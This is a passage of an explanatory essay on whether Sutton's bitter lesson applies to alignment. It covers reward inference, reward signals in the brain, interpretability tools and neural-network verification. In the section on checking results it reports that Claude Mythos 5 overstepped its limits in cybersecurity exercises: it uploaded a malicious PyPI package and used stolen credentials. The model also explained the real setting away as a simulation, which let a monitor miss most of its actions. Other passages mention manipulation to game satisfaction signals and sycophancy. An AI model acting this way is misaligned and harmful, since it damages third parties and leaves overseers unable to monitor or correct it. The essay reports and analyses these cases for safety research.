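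| Explanation | What Mira wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mostly to be healthy | Well at lunch, badly when tired |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed script: salad at lunch, crisps at night |
| Perfectly rational | Salad at lunch and crisps at night, for their own sake | She takes what she wants most |
| Perfectly irrational | Not to eat salad at lunch or crisps at night | She takes what she wants least |
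| Reversed | Mostly to be unhealthy | She plans for the opposite of what she wants, and does this badly when tired |

The perfectly rational Mira gives a reward of 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and always picks the highest reward. The perfectly irrational Mira gives −1 to what she does and 0 to everything else, and always picks the lowest. The indifferent Mira values everything at 0. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs of reward and decision rule degenerate, and anyone can construct them for any behaviour.

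Watching Mira for another ten years wouldn't show which of the five explanations is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all five still fit. An AI that acted on the wrong one might serve her crisps at lunch or make her ill on purpose. They also show that, without further assumptions, the observer can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the loss from the worst possible mistake.

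Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Mira's behaviour, and the degenerate ones add only a line or two of code to that. The ordinary explanation also has to specify how much tiredness impairs her judgement, and whether it does so more for crisps than for chocolate, so a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate explanations. That preference also can't distinguish the ordinary explanation from the reversed one, since they differ by little more than two minus signs.

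Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest for any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the ordinary explanation is much longer, partly because a person's biases involve so much numerical detail. If the conjecture is true, more compute or data alone would not lead a system to the ordinary explanation. Developers would have to add "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

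### Weak assumptions and human text

Those assumptions might not need to be elaborate. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal ones would let a system infer the rest from enough data. Grid experiments by Shah and colleagues support that hope, since the network with no known rewards to learn from did well only when its training started from the assumption that people plan well.

The Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models includes a similar assumption, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the indifferent, irrational and reversed versions of Mira. It doesn't rule out the perfectly rational one, and a reward model trained on her choices would learn that crisps at night are good for her. A weak assumption can therefore remove random errors but leave systematic ones.

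Human writing may help with these, because people write about their regrets. Mira might tell a friend that she wishes she hadn't eaten the crisps, and novels, advice columns and diaries contain many similar remarks. A language model trained to predict such text has to learn when people call a choice a mistake. Developers could then have it interpret Mira's behaviour as other people would. They would supply only a brief assumption, roughly that a system should trust what people say about their wants and errors, and the details about tiredness and crisps would come from the data.

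This doesn't strictly get around the proof, because writing is behaviour too, and somebody could explain every text ever written as the work of people who always say the opposite of what they mean. But few developers would object to assuming this is false. If the argument about human text is right, the proof shows that people have to supply something, but it could be very little.

People don't agree on what counts as a mistake, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. A model trained on human writing learns all this variety, and somebody still has to choose whose judgement it should follow. Delphi reproduced both its crowdworkers' judgements and their blind spots.

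A language model may also predict what people want without acting on it. For example, it may correctly predict that Mira will regret the crisps but have no tendency to help her avoid them. Developers have to create that tendency through training, which needs a score, so they face overoptimisation again.

### Reward signals in the brain

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. Evolution is one possible source. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on the "sweet lesson", has argued since 2016 that the brain probably contains many specific cost functions that evolution built, each training part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

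He points out that evolution could not have rewarded only survival and reproduction, because an animal that learned only from those results would learn too late. Evolution rewards intermediate things instead, and these differ between species. Young squirrels pay attention to acorns and beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure as those in humans.

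It is less obvious how an inborn reward could respond to something like the respect of a colleague, since no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a colleague. Steve Byrnes, whose division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems Marblestone adopts, has a proposal for this. He thinks that some circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is his best-developed example:

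1. Inborn circuits make a baby laugh when it notices slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict when the laughter will come. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade.
3. As the child learns more abstract ideas, such as an awkward social situation, the same assessor comes to respond to those, and people laugh at jokes.

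In this way, a simple, fixed signal can become attached to complicated concepts the learner found for itself. If Byrnes is right, a similar process connects inborn social rewards to ideas such as friendship and shame.

Some findings fit the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places most of the steering subsystem. One would expect this if evolution had specified those regions in detail and left the cortex to learn. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which respond to different combinations of features and send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the song the bird remembers from its tutor. These results suggest that brains use many specialised rewards, but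 they don't show that Thought Assessors exist or that human kindness arises from them.

The important claim for premise 3 is that a general learning algorithm can depend on a very specific objective. The bitter lesson could then hold for the learning algorithm but give developers little guidance about the reward. A defender of Sutton might reply that evolution is itself a general method, a search through enormous numbers of animals, and that a large enough search could find good reward signals again. Developers who ran such a search would still have to decide what to select for. Evolution selected for the number of surviving descendants, and it produced creatures that deceive as well as help one another.

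Marblestone concedes that all this matters much less if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. Byrnes expects they won't be, and that researchers will end up building something like the brain, with a system that never stops learning and a fixed source of reward. If language models are enough, choosing good rewards would still matter, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning, but the circuits of the hypothalamus would be a doubtful guide. Even a complete account of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a machine far more capable than people. Marblestone thinks refining the theory would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

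### Rewards from experience

Sutton argues that the reward should come from experience. He, David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program, and other researchers hypothesised that maximising total reward may be enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. Sutton discussed the hypothesis in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a recorded conversation with Stephen Hanson. It concerns what a system could learn from a reward and does not specify which reward would make the system good for people.

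Silver and Sutton addressed this question in their 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience". They want agents to learn mostly from the measured consequences of their actions, and much less from how people judge those actions beforehand. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity. A neural network would combine such signals into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust that network over time, so a little human guidance could direct a great deal of independent learning. If an agent's behaviour began to worry people, their concern would change its reward. Silver and Sutton did not claim that this guarantees alignment.

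Byrnes replied the same year that the plan leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. An agent that learns to maximise signs of a user's satisfaction also gains when it produces those signs by deceiving or manipulating the user. He has called for research on reward functions, which he thinks get too little attention compared with the algorithms that learn from them.

The work on overoptimisation gives some support to both sides. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is a reward model with better sensors and constant retraining, and Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining delays the fall in true reward. But a measured heart rate is still a stand-in for health. Feedback can correct the measure only where the user notices a problem, and people didn't always notice one even when watching a robot hand for two seconds.

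### Checking the result

*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), written long before "The Bitter Lesson", argued that a successful AI has to be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly. Otherwise, a person has to make that assessment and any necessary changes. In a separate piece, Sutton (2001) noted that checking a piece of knowledge can be far harder than stating it. Anybody can write down that the lunchroom is one floor below, but to verify this, a system has to refer to what happens when it goes down.

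This fits the bitter lesson well, because a system that can check itself can improve with more compute and no extra human work. It also suggests where the lesson might stop applying. An AI can go downstairs and look for the lunchroom, but to find out whether it is doing what people want, it has to ask or watch them. It then relies again on limited judgements and on behaviour that has several explanations.

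Some work takes longer to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and that somebody can propose a new diet in a sentence but would need years to test it. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. Safety tests for AI models are a kind of answer key. Their designers decide in advance how a model should behave in a particular situation, so the tests work best for situations that somebody has thought of.

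In September 2026 Anthropic described a failure of such tests. In four incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had been told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

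Anthropic's audits of the model before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Once it knew what to look for, it built a test from the incident. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

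The training of Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on an objective that people design. In a few early training tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

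Anthropic now considers dropping the tasks a mistake, and the evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. An AI grader then scored how readily each version explained away inconvenient evidence in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The copy averaged about 2.8, the released model 4.1, and the model at the midpoint 5.2. Still, people designed the tasks that helped, and Anthropic could not clearly see their value from the scores it had at the time.

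Gao and colleagues did not study the kind of overoptimisation in which a system manipulates the measure itself, because their models were too weak to do it. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 did this deliberately, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. But when Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning made the setting look simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

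## Interpretability by hand and by trained models

Anthropic's monitor missed most of the PyPI incident because it relied on what the model had written about its own situation. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and parameters, so they don't have to rely on the model's own account. The field has moved roughly as Sutton would expect. Researchers first traced networks by hand, then used trained models for parts of the analysis, and some now train one model to explain another.

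### A circuit traced by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier words in a text to later positions. To find out which of the 144 heads matter for this task, the researchers used a method they called path patching:

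1. They ran the model on a sentence and recorded the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong name, which averaged 3.56.
2. They ran it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, which takes away the information the task needs.
3. They ran the first sentence again, but replaced what one head passed to a later part of the network with what it had passed on for the altered sentence.
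4. If the gap shrank a lot, the head mattered. They then looked for earlier heads that fed into it, and so worked backwards from the output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) identifies 26 attention heads of seven kinds that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for "subject") turn the attention of later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

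When the researchers disabled all the Name Mover Heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally do this job took over. Two more heads consistently make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

With everything outside the circuit replaced by average values, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the gap. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues checked whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model affected both equally, as it should if the circuit is complete. It did for heads chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the worst possible choice, the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09. The explanation therefore leaves out something important. It did lead the researchers to predict correctly that an extra sentence mentioning Mary again would confuse the model. GPT-2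 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. The researchers admit that somebody could have found this weakness without the circuit.

Five researchers did all this work on one kind of sentence in one small model. They skipped several checks for lack of time and did not work out the role of the network's other main components, the layers between the attention heads. When they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the corresponding heads behaved differently, so they would have to redo much of the analysis. Faster computers would have sped up the patching, but people still had to guess what each head was doing and design an experiment to test the guess.

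### Sparse autoencoders and automatic descriptions

Individual neurons are harder to read than heads, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so that each concept is a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions from the activations a of one layer:

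1. An encoder scores a against a long list of directions, typically several times as many as a has numbers.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, scores of 0.2, 3.1, 0.4 and 2.5 become 0, 3.1, 0 and 2.5.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the scores that remain, giving a′.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error ‖a − a′‖².

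Because the autoencoder keeps only a few scores for each input, it has to learn directions that recur across many inputs. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. By 2024 Anthropic had used this method to extract millions of these directions, which researchers call features, from Claude 3 Sonnet.

Nobody can interpret millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. In a later version, software collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. Another model, which sees only the description, predicts how active the feature will be on new passages. The description's score is the correlation between those predictions and the real activity. Once people have designed this procedure, they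 can produce more descriptions by using more compute.

The results were less useful than many researchers had hoped. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations for one purpose, at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar settings. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, also notes that some of the features have no clear meaning that anyone could act on.

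Sparse autoencoders use more compute and less labour than hand analysis, so they pass the bitter lesson's test, which hand-traced circuits fail. Their weakness is that they are trained to copy activations accurately, which is only a proxy for giving a useful explanation.

### Training one model to explain another

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the five researchers who traced the GPT-2 circuit, has since proposed a different objective. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* he recommends choosing a task that a system can't do well without learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or picking out neurons that switch a behaviour off. A computer can check the answers, so developers can train the system on as many examples as their budget allows. They also have to get what it has learned into a form that people can use. If this works,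 interpretability would have a definite target that a machine can score, as Go did.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2025), from the research lab Transluce, builds such an assistant and uses it to explain the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. An encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, scores Llama's activations against 32,768 concepts and keeps only the top 16 for each token as a bottleneck. The decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trainable parameters, has to answer a plain-English question from these concepts, without the original activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pass on concepts that help with many different questions.

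The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on 48-token passages of web text. Llama read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed its activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. This needs no human labels. The target was the real text, which is not quite the same as Llama's behaviour, but training on Llama's own predictions worked slightly worse.

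The team then froze the encoder and taught the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about a user, such as whether they were married. On gender and age, which this training had left out, the assistant needed 36 million tokens of web text to match LatentQA, an earlier decoder that reads the activations directly.

They also tested whether the assistant could reveal things that Llama does not:

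- **Disguised requests.** They hid 50 dangerous requests in three kinds of misleading prompt, one of which presented the instructions as part of a dream. On the dream prompts, the assistant recognised the dangerous request 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%.
- **Secret hints.** They asked for large prime numbers and slipped Llama the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama about it afterwards, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. Both trained decoders often revealed the hint.
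- **Implanted concepts.** They added one of 58 concepts to Llama's activations and asked what it was thinking about. The assistant named the concept far more often than Llama or LatentQA did, although it had never trained on such cases.

The assistant generally improved with more training text, as the bitter lesson would lead one to expect of a general method. On the most complicated disguise, it did not begin to recognise the requests until about 72 million tokens. But the improvement stopped sooner than Steinhardt would have liked. Measures of how easily people could understand the concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens, which is very little text for a language model. By then, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 concepts had overtaken the assistant. They also named implanted concepts more accurately, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they may still be the best way to build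 a dictionary of concepts. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output levelled off too, so the team suspects that predicting text is too easy an objective to keep teaching the encoder new things.

The bottleneck also hurt performance on one of the disguises, where removing it more than tripled the assistant's success. Activation oracles, which another group introduced in 2025, have no bottleneck. Like LatentQA, they answer questions directly from activations, but they are trained on about a million examples. Barez reports that this helped them with unfamiliar cases, including models that developers later fine-tuned. But someone who doubts an oracle's answer has no short list of concepts to inspect.

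### Practical tests or full understanding

Steinhardt was responding to a dispute about what interpretability is for. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team that lost faith in sparse autoencoders, argues for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers measure their progress on concrete safety tasks. The comparison with linear probes is a good argument for this, because nobody would have known how little sparse autoencoders added if the team had judged them only by how sensible their features looked.

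Leo Gao, who led the work on overoptimisation, defends the ambitious aim of understanding networks completely from the bottom up. The GPT-2 circuit supports him in one respect, because an account that reproduced 87% of the model's performance still failed when the researchers removed certain heads. A developer who wants to predict how a model will behave in untested situations needs to know about its backup parts as well as the ones it usually uses.

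Steinhardt thinks the pragmatists pay too little attention to how networks build complicated ideas from simpler ones. He thinks the ambitious programme is very indirect and may be impossible. In his proposal, the trained assistant would acquire the full understanding, and people would ask it practical questions. He also thinks sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's true building blocks.

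This division of labour is attractive if the assistant comes to understand the network, but Steinhardt only presumes that it would with enough data and a large enough model. The plateau is a reason for caution, though Huang and colleagues tried only one kind of encoder on one model. Under the proposal, people would also rely on a system that understands the network instead of understanding it themselves, and they would have to decide how far to trust that system.

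### Whether designs based on interpretability last

Critics also use the bitter lesson against anything that developers might build with interpretability. They expect researchers to turn insights into specialised designs that simpler systems will beat once scaled up. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that designs based on interpretability don't have to be specialised.

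Potts's example is how transformers keep track of word order. A transformer processes all the words of a text at once, so its designers must add a signal marking each word's position. Early designs used absolute positions, with a separate signal for the first word, the second word and so on. Researchers who studied trained transformers found the limits of this scheme and devised better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. He says that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough, and that the new schemes contain no human knowledge about the content of the text.

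This is a fair answer to the claim that insight always leads to designs that don't scale. It is weaker as a defence of this field's methods, because Potts counts the research as interpretability only in a broad sense that would include much of the ordinary work of improving networks. His example of induction heads is closer to those methods. These heads, which Wang and colleagues found in their circuit, recognise a repeated pattern and predict how it will continue. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers.

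Potts is less confident about safety. He cites GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users excessively in 2025. People noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find the cause.

The company Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training, an approach it calls intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate language. Ordinary training teaches it both arithmetic and pirate talk. With a sparse autoencoder, developers can split the change that each training example would cause into parts and label them. They could then keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate talk, or let a language model guided by a constitution make these choices for every example.

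Simply deleting the part of a network that represents the pirate concept doesn't work, because the network learns another way to represent it during training. Goodfire says its methods work with gradient descent instead of against it. It denies that it would write human rules into networks, and claims that adding more computation to training puts it "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson".

Goodfire sells this technology, so its confidence needs independent support. It reports one early result in which it trained a probe to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and used the probe's output as a reward. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not learn to evade it by changing its own activations. The method reduced hallucinations and kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Goodfire admits that its techniques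 so far shape only fairly simple behaviour.

Intentional design looks better than a hand-written rule on the three questions from earlier, since the human knowledge enters through the objective and trained models do most of the labour. The danger is overoptimisation, where a developer who trains a model against an interpretability tool may end up with a model that looks fine only when examined with that tool, and have no independent way to check it. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need less compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keeping those that need more, such as activation oracles, for testing. It concedes that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so a model that evades one might evade others.

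### Checking a trained explainer

A claim about why a model does something is harder to check than a prediction of what it will do, which can be compared with its later behaviour. When Llama refuses a harmful request, the reason it gives is usually that it is protecting the user. Huang and colleagues asked their decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and in about half of 50 cases the decoder's answer mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts behind the answer had a description that mentioned legal contexts. This may be weak evidence, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on a great deal of ordinary text. Running the same check on harmless requests would help to settle whether it is.

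Their other example is more convincing. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what Llama was considering besides numbers, the decoder mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were active in more than 90%. In earlier work, researchers had suppressed neurons related to dates and found that Llama then got the comparison right. This intervention is a better test than agreement between two descriptions because it shows that those neurons affect the answer.

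Models also do much of the grading. GPT-5-mini judged whether the decoder's answers were correct in the three tests above. For the disguised requests, Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of their question and kept the best one for each method. This is fair to the competing methods but probably makes every method look better than it would in normal use.

Researchers can check an automatic explainer against a well-known circuit, but a language model may already know the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and lists the "canonical heads reported" in published work. An agent asked to discover that circuit could do well by remembering it. GPT-5 also got details wrong. It credited the circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues, who discovered it, worked at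 Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. It described the S-Inhibition Heads as pushing down the wrong name's score, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the Name Mover Heads.

Barez thinks prediction is the wrong standard, because a system trained to predict could give explanations that sound right but don't help anybody catch a mistake. In his example, a doctor's AI system attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency. A good explanation would show that the system relied on what is common at the patient's age, so that a doctor who knows the patient is an exception could correct it. Barez would measure explanations by whether they help experts find errors and whether the resulting fixes work. This is still a research agenda, and it would make progress depend on experts' time, which doesn't get cheaper as computation does.

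As a compromise, Steinhardt suggests adding a reward for how well people perform with an assistant's help, and using a language model in place of the people. This would scale, but the reward would again come from a stand-in for human judgement.

### A theory from cognitive science

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) tests the value of an imported idea, global workspace theory, in interpretability. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel without our awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The paper gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts posture and breathing unnoticed, but who can describe and think about an image that comes to mind.

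Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They took five properties of conscious information from global workspace theory and related theories: people can report it, call it to mind on purpose, reason with it step by step and use it for many different tasks, and it makes up only a small part of what the brain is processing. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

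They started with the first property and built a tool, the Jacobian lens, to find whatever a model is in a position to say:

1. They measured how a small change in the activations at a middle layer changes the activations at the end of the network. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.03, the rate is 3. The full table of such rates is called a Jacobian.
2. They averaged this table over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in the text, to separate a general readiness to say a word from its use in one particular sentence.
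3. To read the activations in a new case, they multiplied them by the averaged table and applied the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for every token. The top tokens are the reading.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while computing 3² − 2 internally, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither word appeared in the output.

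The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the concept it had chosen for another. When they used the directions the lens had found, the new concept reached the top five candidate answers in 88% of trials. They also split the ordinary representation of each concept into the part the lens could read and the remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

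Anthropic asked outside experts for comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the brain-based version of global workspace theory. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the two highlight an experiment with Spanish text in which researchers swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French". Claude then named the wrong language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. The theory predicts this kind of split between deliberate and automatic processing.

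The theory partly guided the search, though the tool itself owes little to neuroscience. The tool refines the logit lens, which skips the table and applies the model's last step directly, and Gurnee and colleagues found that this older method captures much of the same structure. Someone with no interest in consciousness could have developed the tool. But the theory gave the researchers a reason to start with what a model can report, and a list of other properties to test once they had found the representations involved. They were surprised that the same representations had these properties too.

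The theory also led to new experiments while the researchers were still writing. Dehaene and Naccache suggested tests that they use on people, and Anthropic adapted some of them. In one, a passage hinted at France without naming it, and the model was asked either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the concept of France from the earlier relevant layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one.

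The name implies more than the evidence supports. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers. Patrick Butlin and three other AI consciousness researchers add in the same commentary that nobody has found the separate modules a workspace is supposed to connect. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

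The workspace in Claude emerged in training rather than by Anthropic's design. Researchers used the theory only to decide what to check, so none of this is the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about. His argument applies much more directly to other researchers who have tried to build such a workspace into a network from the start.

The check could be useful for safety. In some of Anthropic's tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model did not mention suspecting that it was being tested. When the researchers removed these concepts, previously hidden harmful tendencies sometimes appeared. Computing the lens for a new model takes a thousand prompts and little human labour, and the readings are already in words. But the basic version can only find concepts that fit in a single token, and people still have to think of the experiments.

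## Formal specifications and proofs

Formal verification, which alignment researchers have borrowed from logic and computer science, uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. A proof can cover every case at once, whereas tests and interpretability tools cover only the cases somebody thinks to examine. More compute helps with some parts of a proof far more than with others. The bitter lesson can still seem to count most clearly against this method, because people write the specifications by hand and, until recently, did most of the proving too.

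### What a proof about a system needs

A proof that an AI system is safe needs three things:

1. A specification of what the system must or must not do.
2. A world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions change them.
3. A checker, a program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before.

Some specifications fit on one line. Suppose an image classifier f gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest score, which for a picture x is c. Researchers often try to prove that small changes to the picture can't alter the label:

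for every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 is one step on the scale that ordinary image files use. The property needs hardly any world model, since it concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. It is also narrow, because the original label may be wrong and the property doesn't cover changes larger than ε, such as those made to some pixels by a piece of tape on a stop sign, as in Brooks's example.

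Nobody can yet write "the system does no serious harm" as a formal specification. The same sentence about a drug dose can help a nurse and endanger someone else, so the specification would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice. Using formal logic doesn't solve the problem that there is no agreed measure of alignment.

### How large a network researchers can verify

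Researchers have compared verification programs in a yearly competition since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program has to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input that violates it. Programs gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, whose developers work mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

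| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
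| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its tasks allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, were the hardest for the winner, although they had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The pixels in their input images could change by only 1/255. The task designers had already removed the easiest images, so the winner would have done better on a random sample.

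Another program, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer tasks. The designers had also removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false claim. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers to other tasks. Even if all 200 proofs were correct, the smaller version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, is about 100,000 times the size of these transformers.

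The programs are not fully reliable. In the regular part of the contest, the organisers rejected at least one answer from eight of the thirteen entries, in some cases because a counterexample was missing or invalid. Most programs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but chips round numbers, so a proof may not quite apply to the network as it runs. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds.

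### Why the cost grows so fast

The simplest way to deal with all inputs at once is to track ranges. For example, we might want to prove that a network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output h₁ + h₂.

1. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active together.
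2. Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1.
3. A better bound makes the split unnecessary. On this range h₁ is never more than (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is never more than (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1, whatever x is.

α,β-CROWN uses bounds like those in step 3 and splits the problem only when they are too loose. But every neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can produce about a billion cases, and ten times as much compute would then pay for only three more neurons.

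Better algorithms probably can't remove this problem. One set of competition tasks encodes logic puzzles as small networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and any program that decides whether the network has a given property also solves the puzzle. Every known method for these puzzles takes exponentially long in the worst case. But the worst case may not be typical, and four programs solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

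Verification of practical networks has become faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 tasks with a limit of just under two minutes per task.

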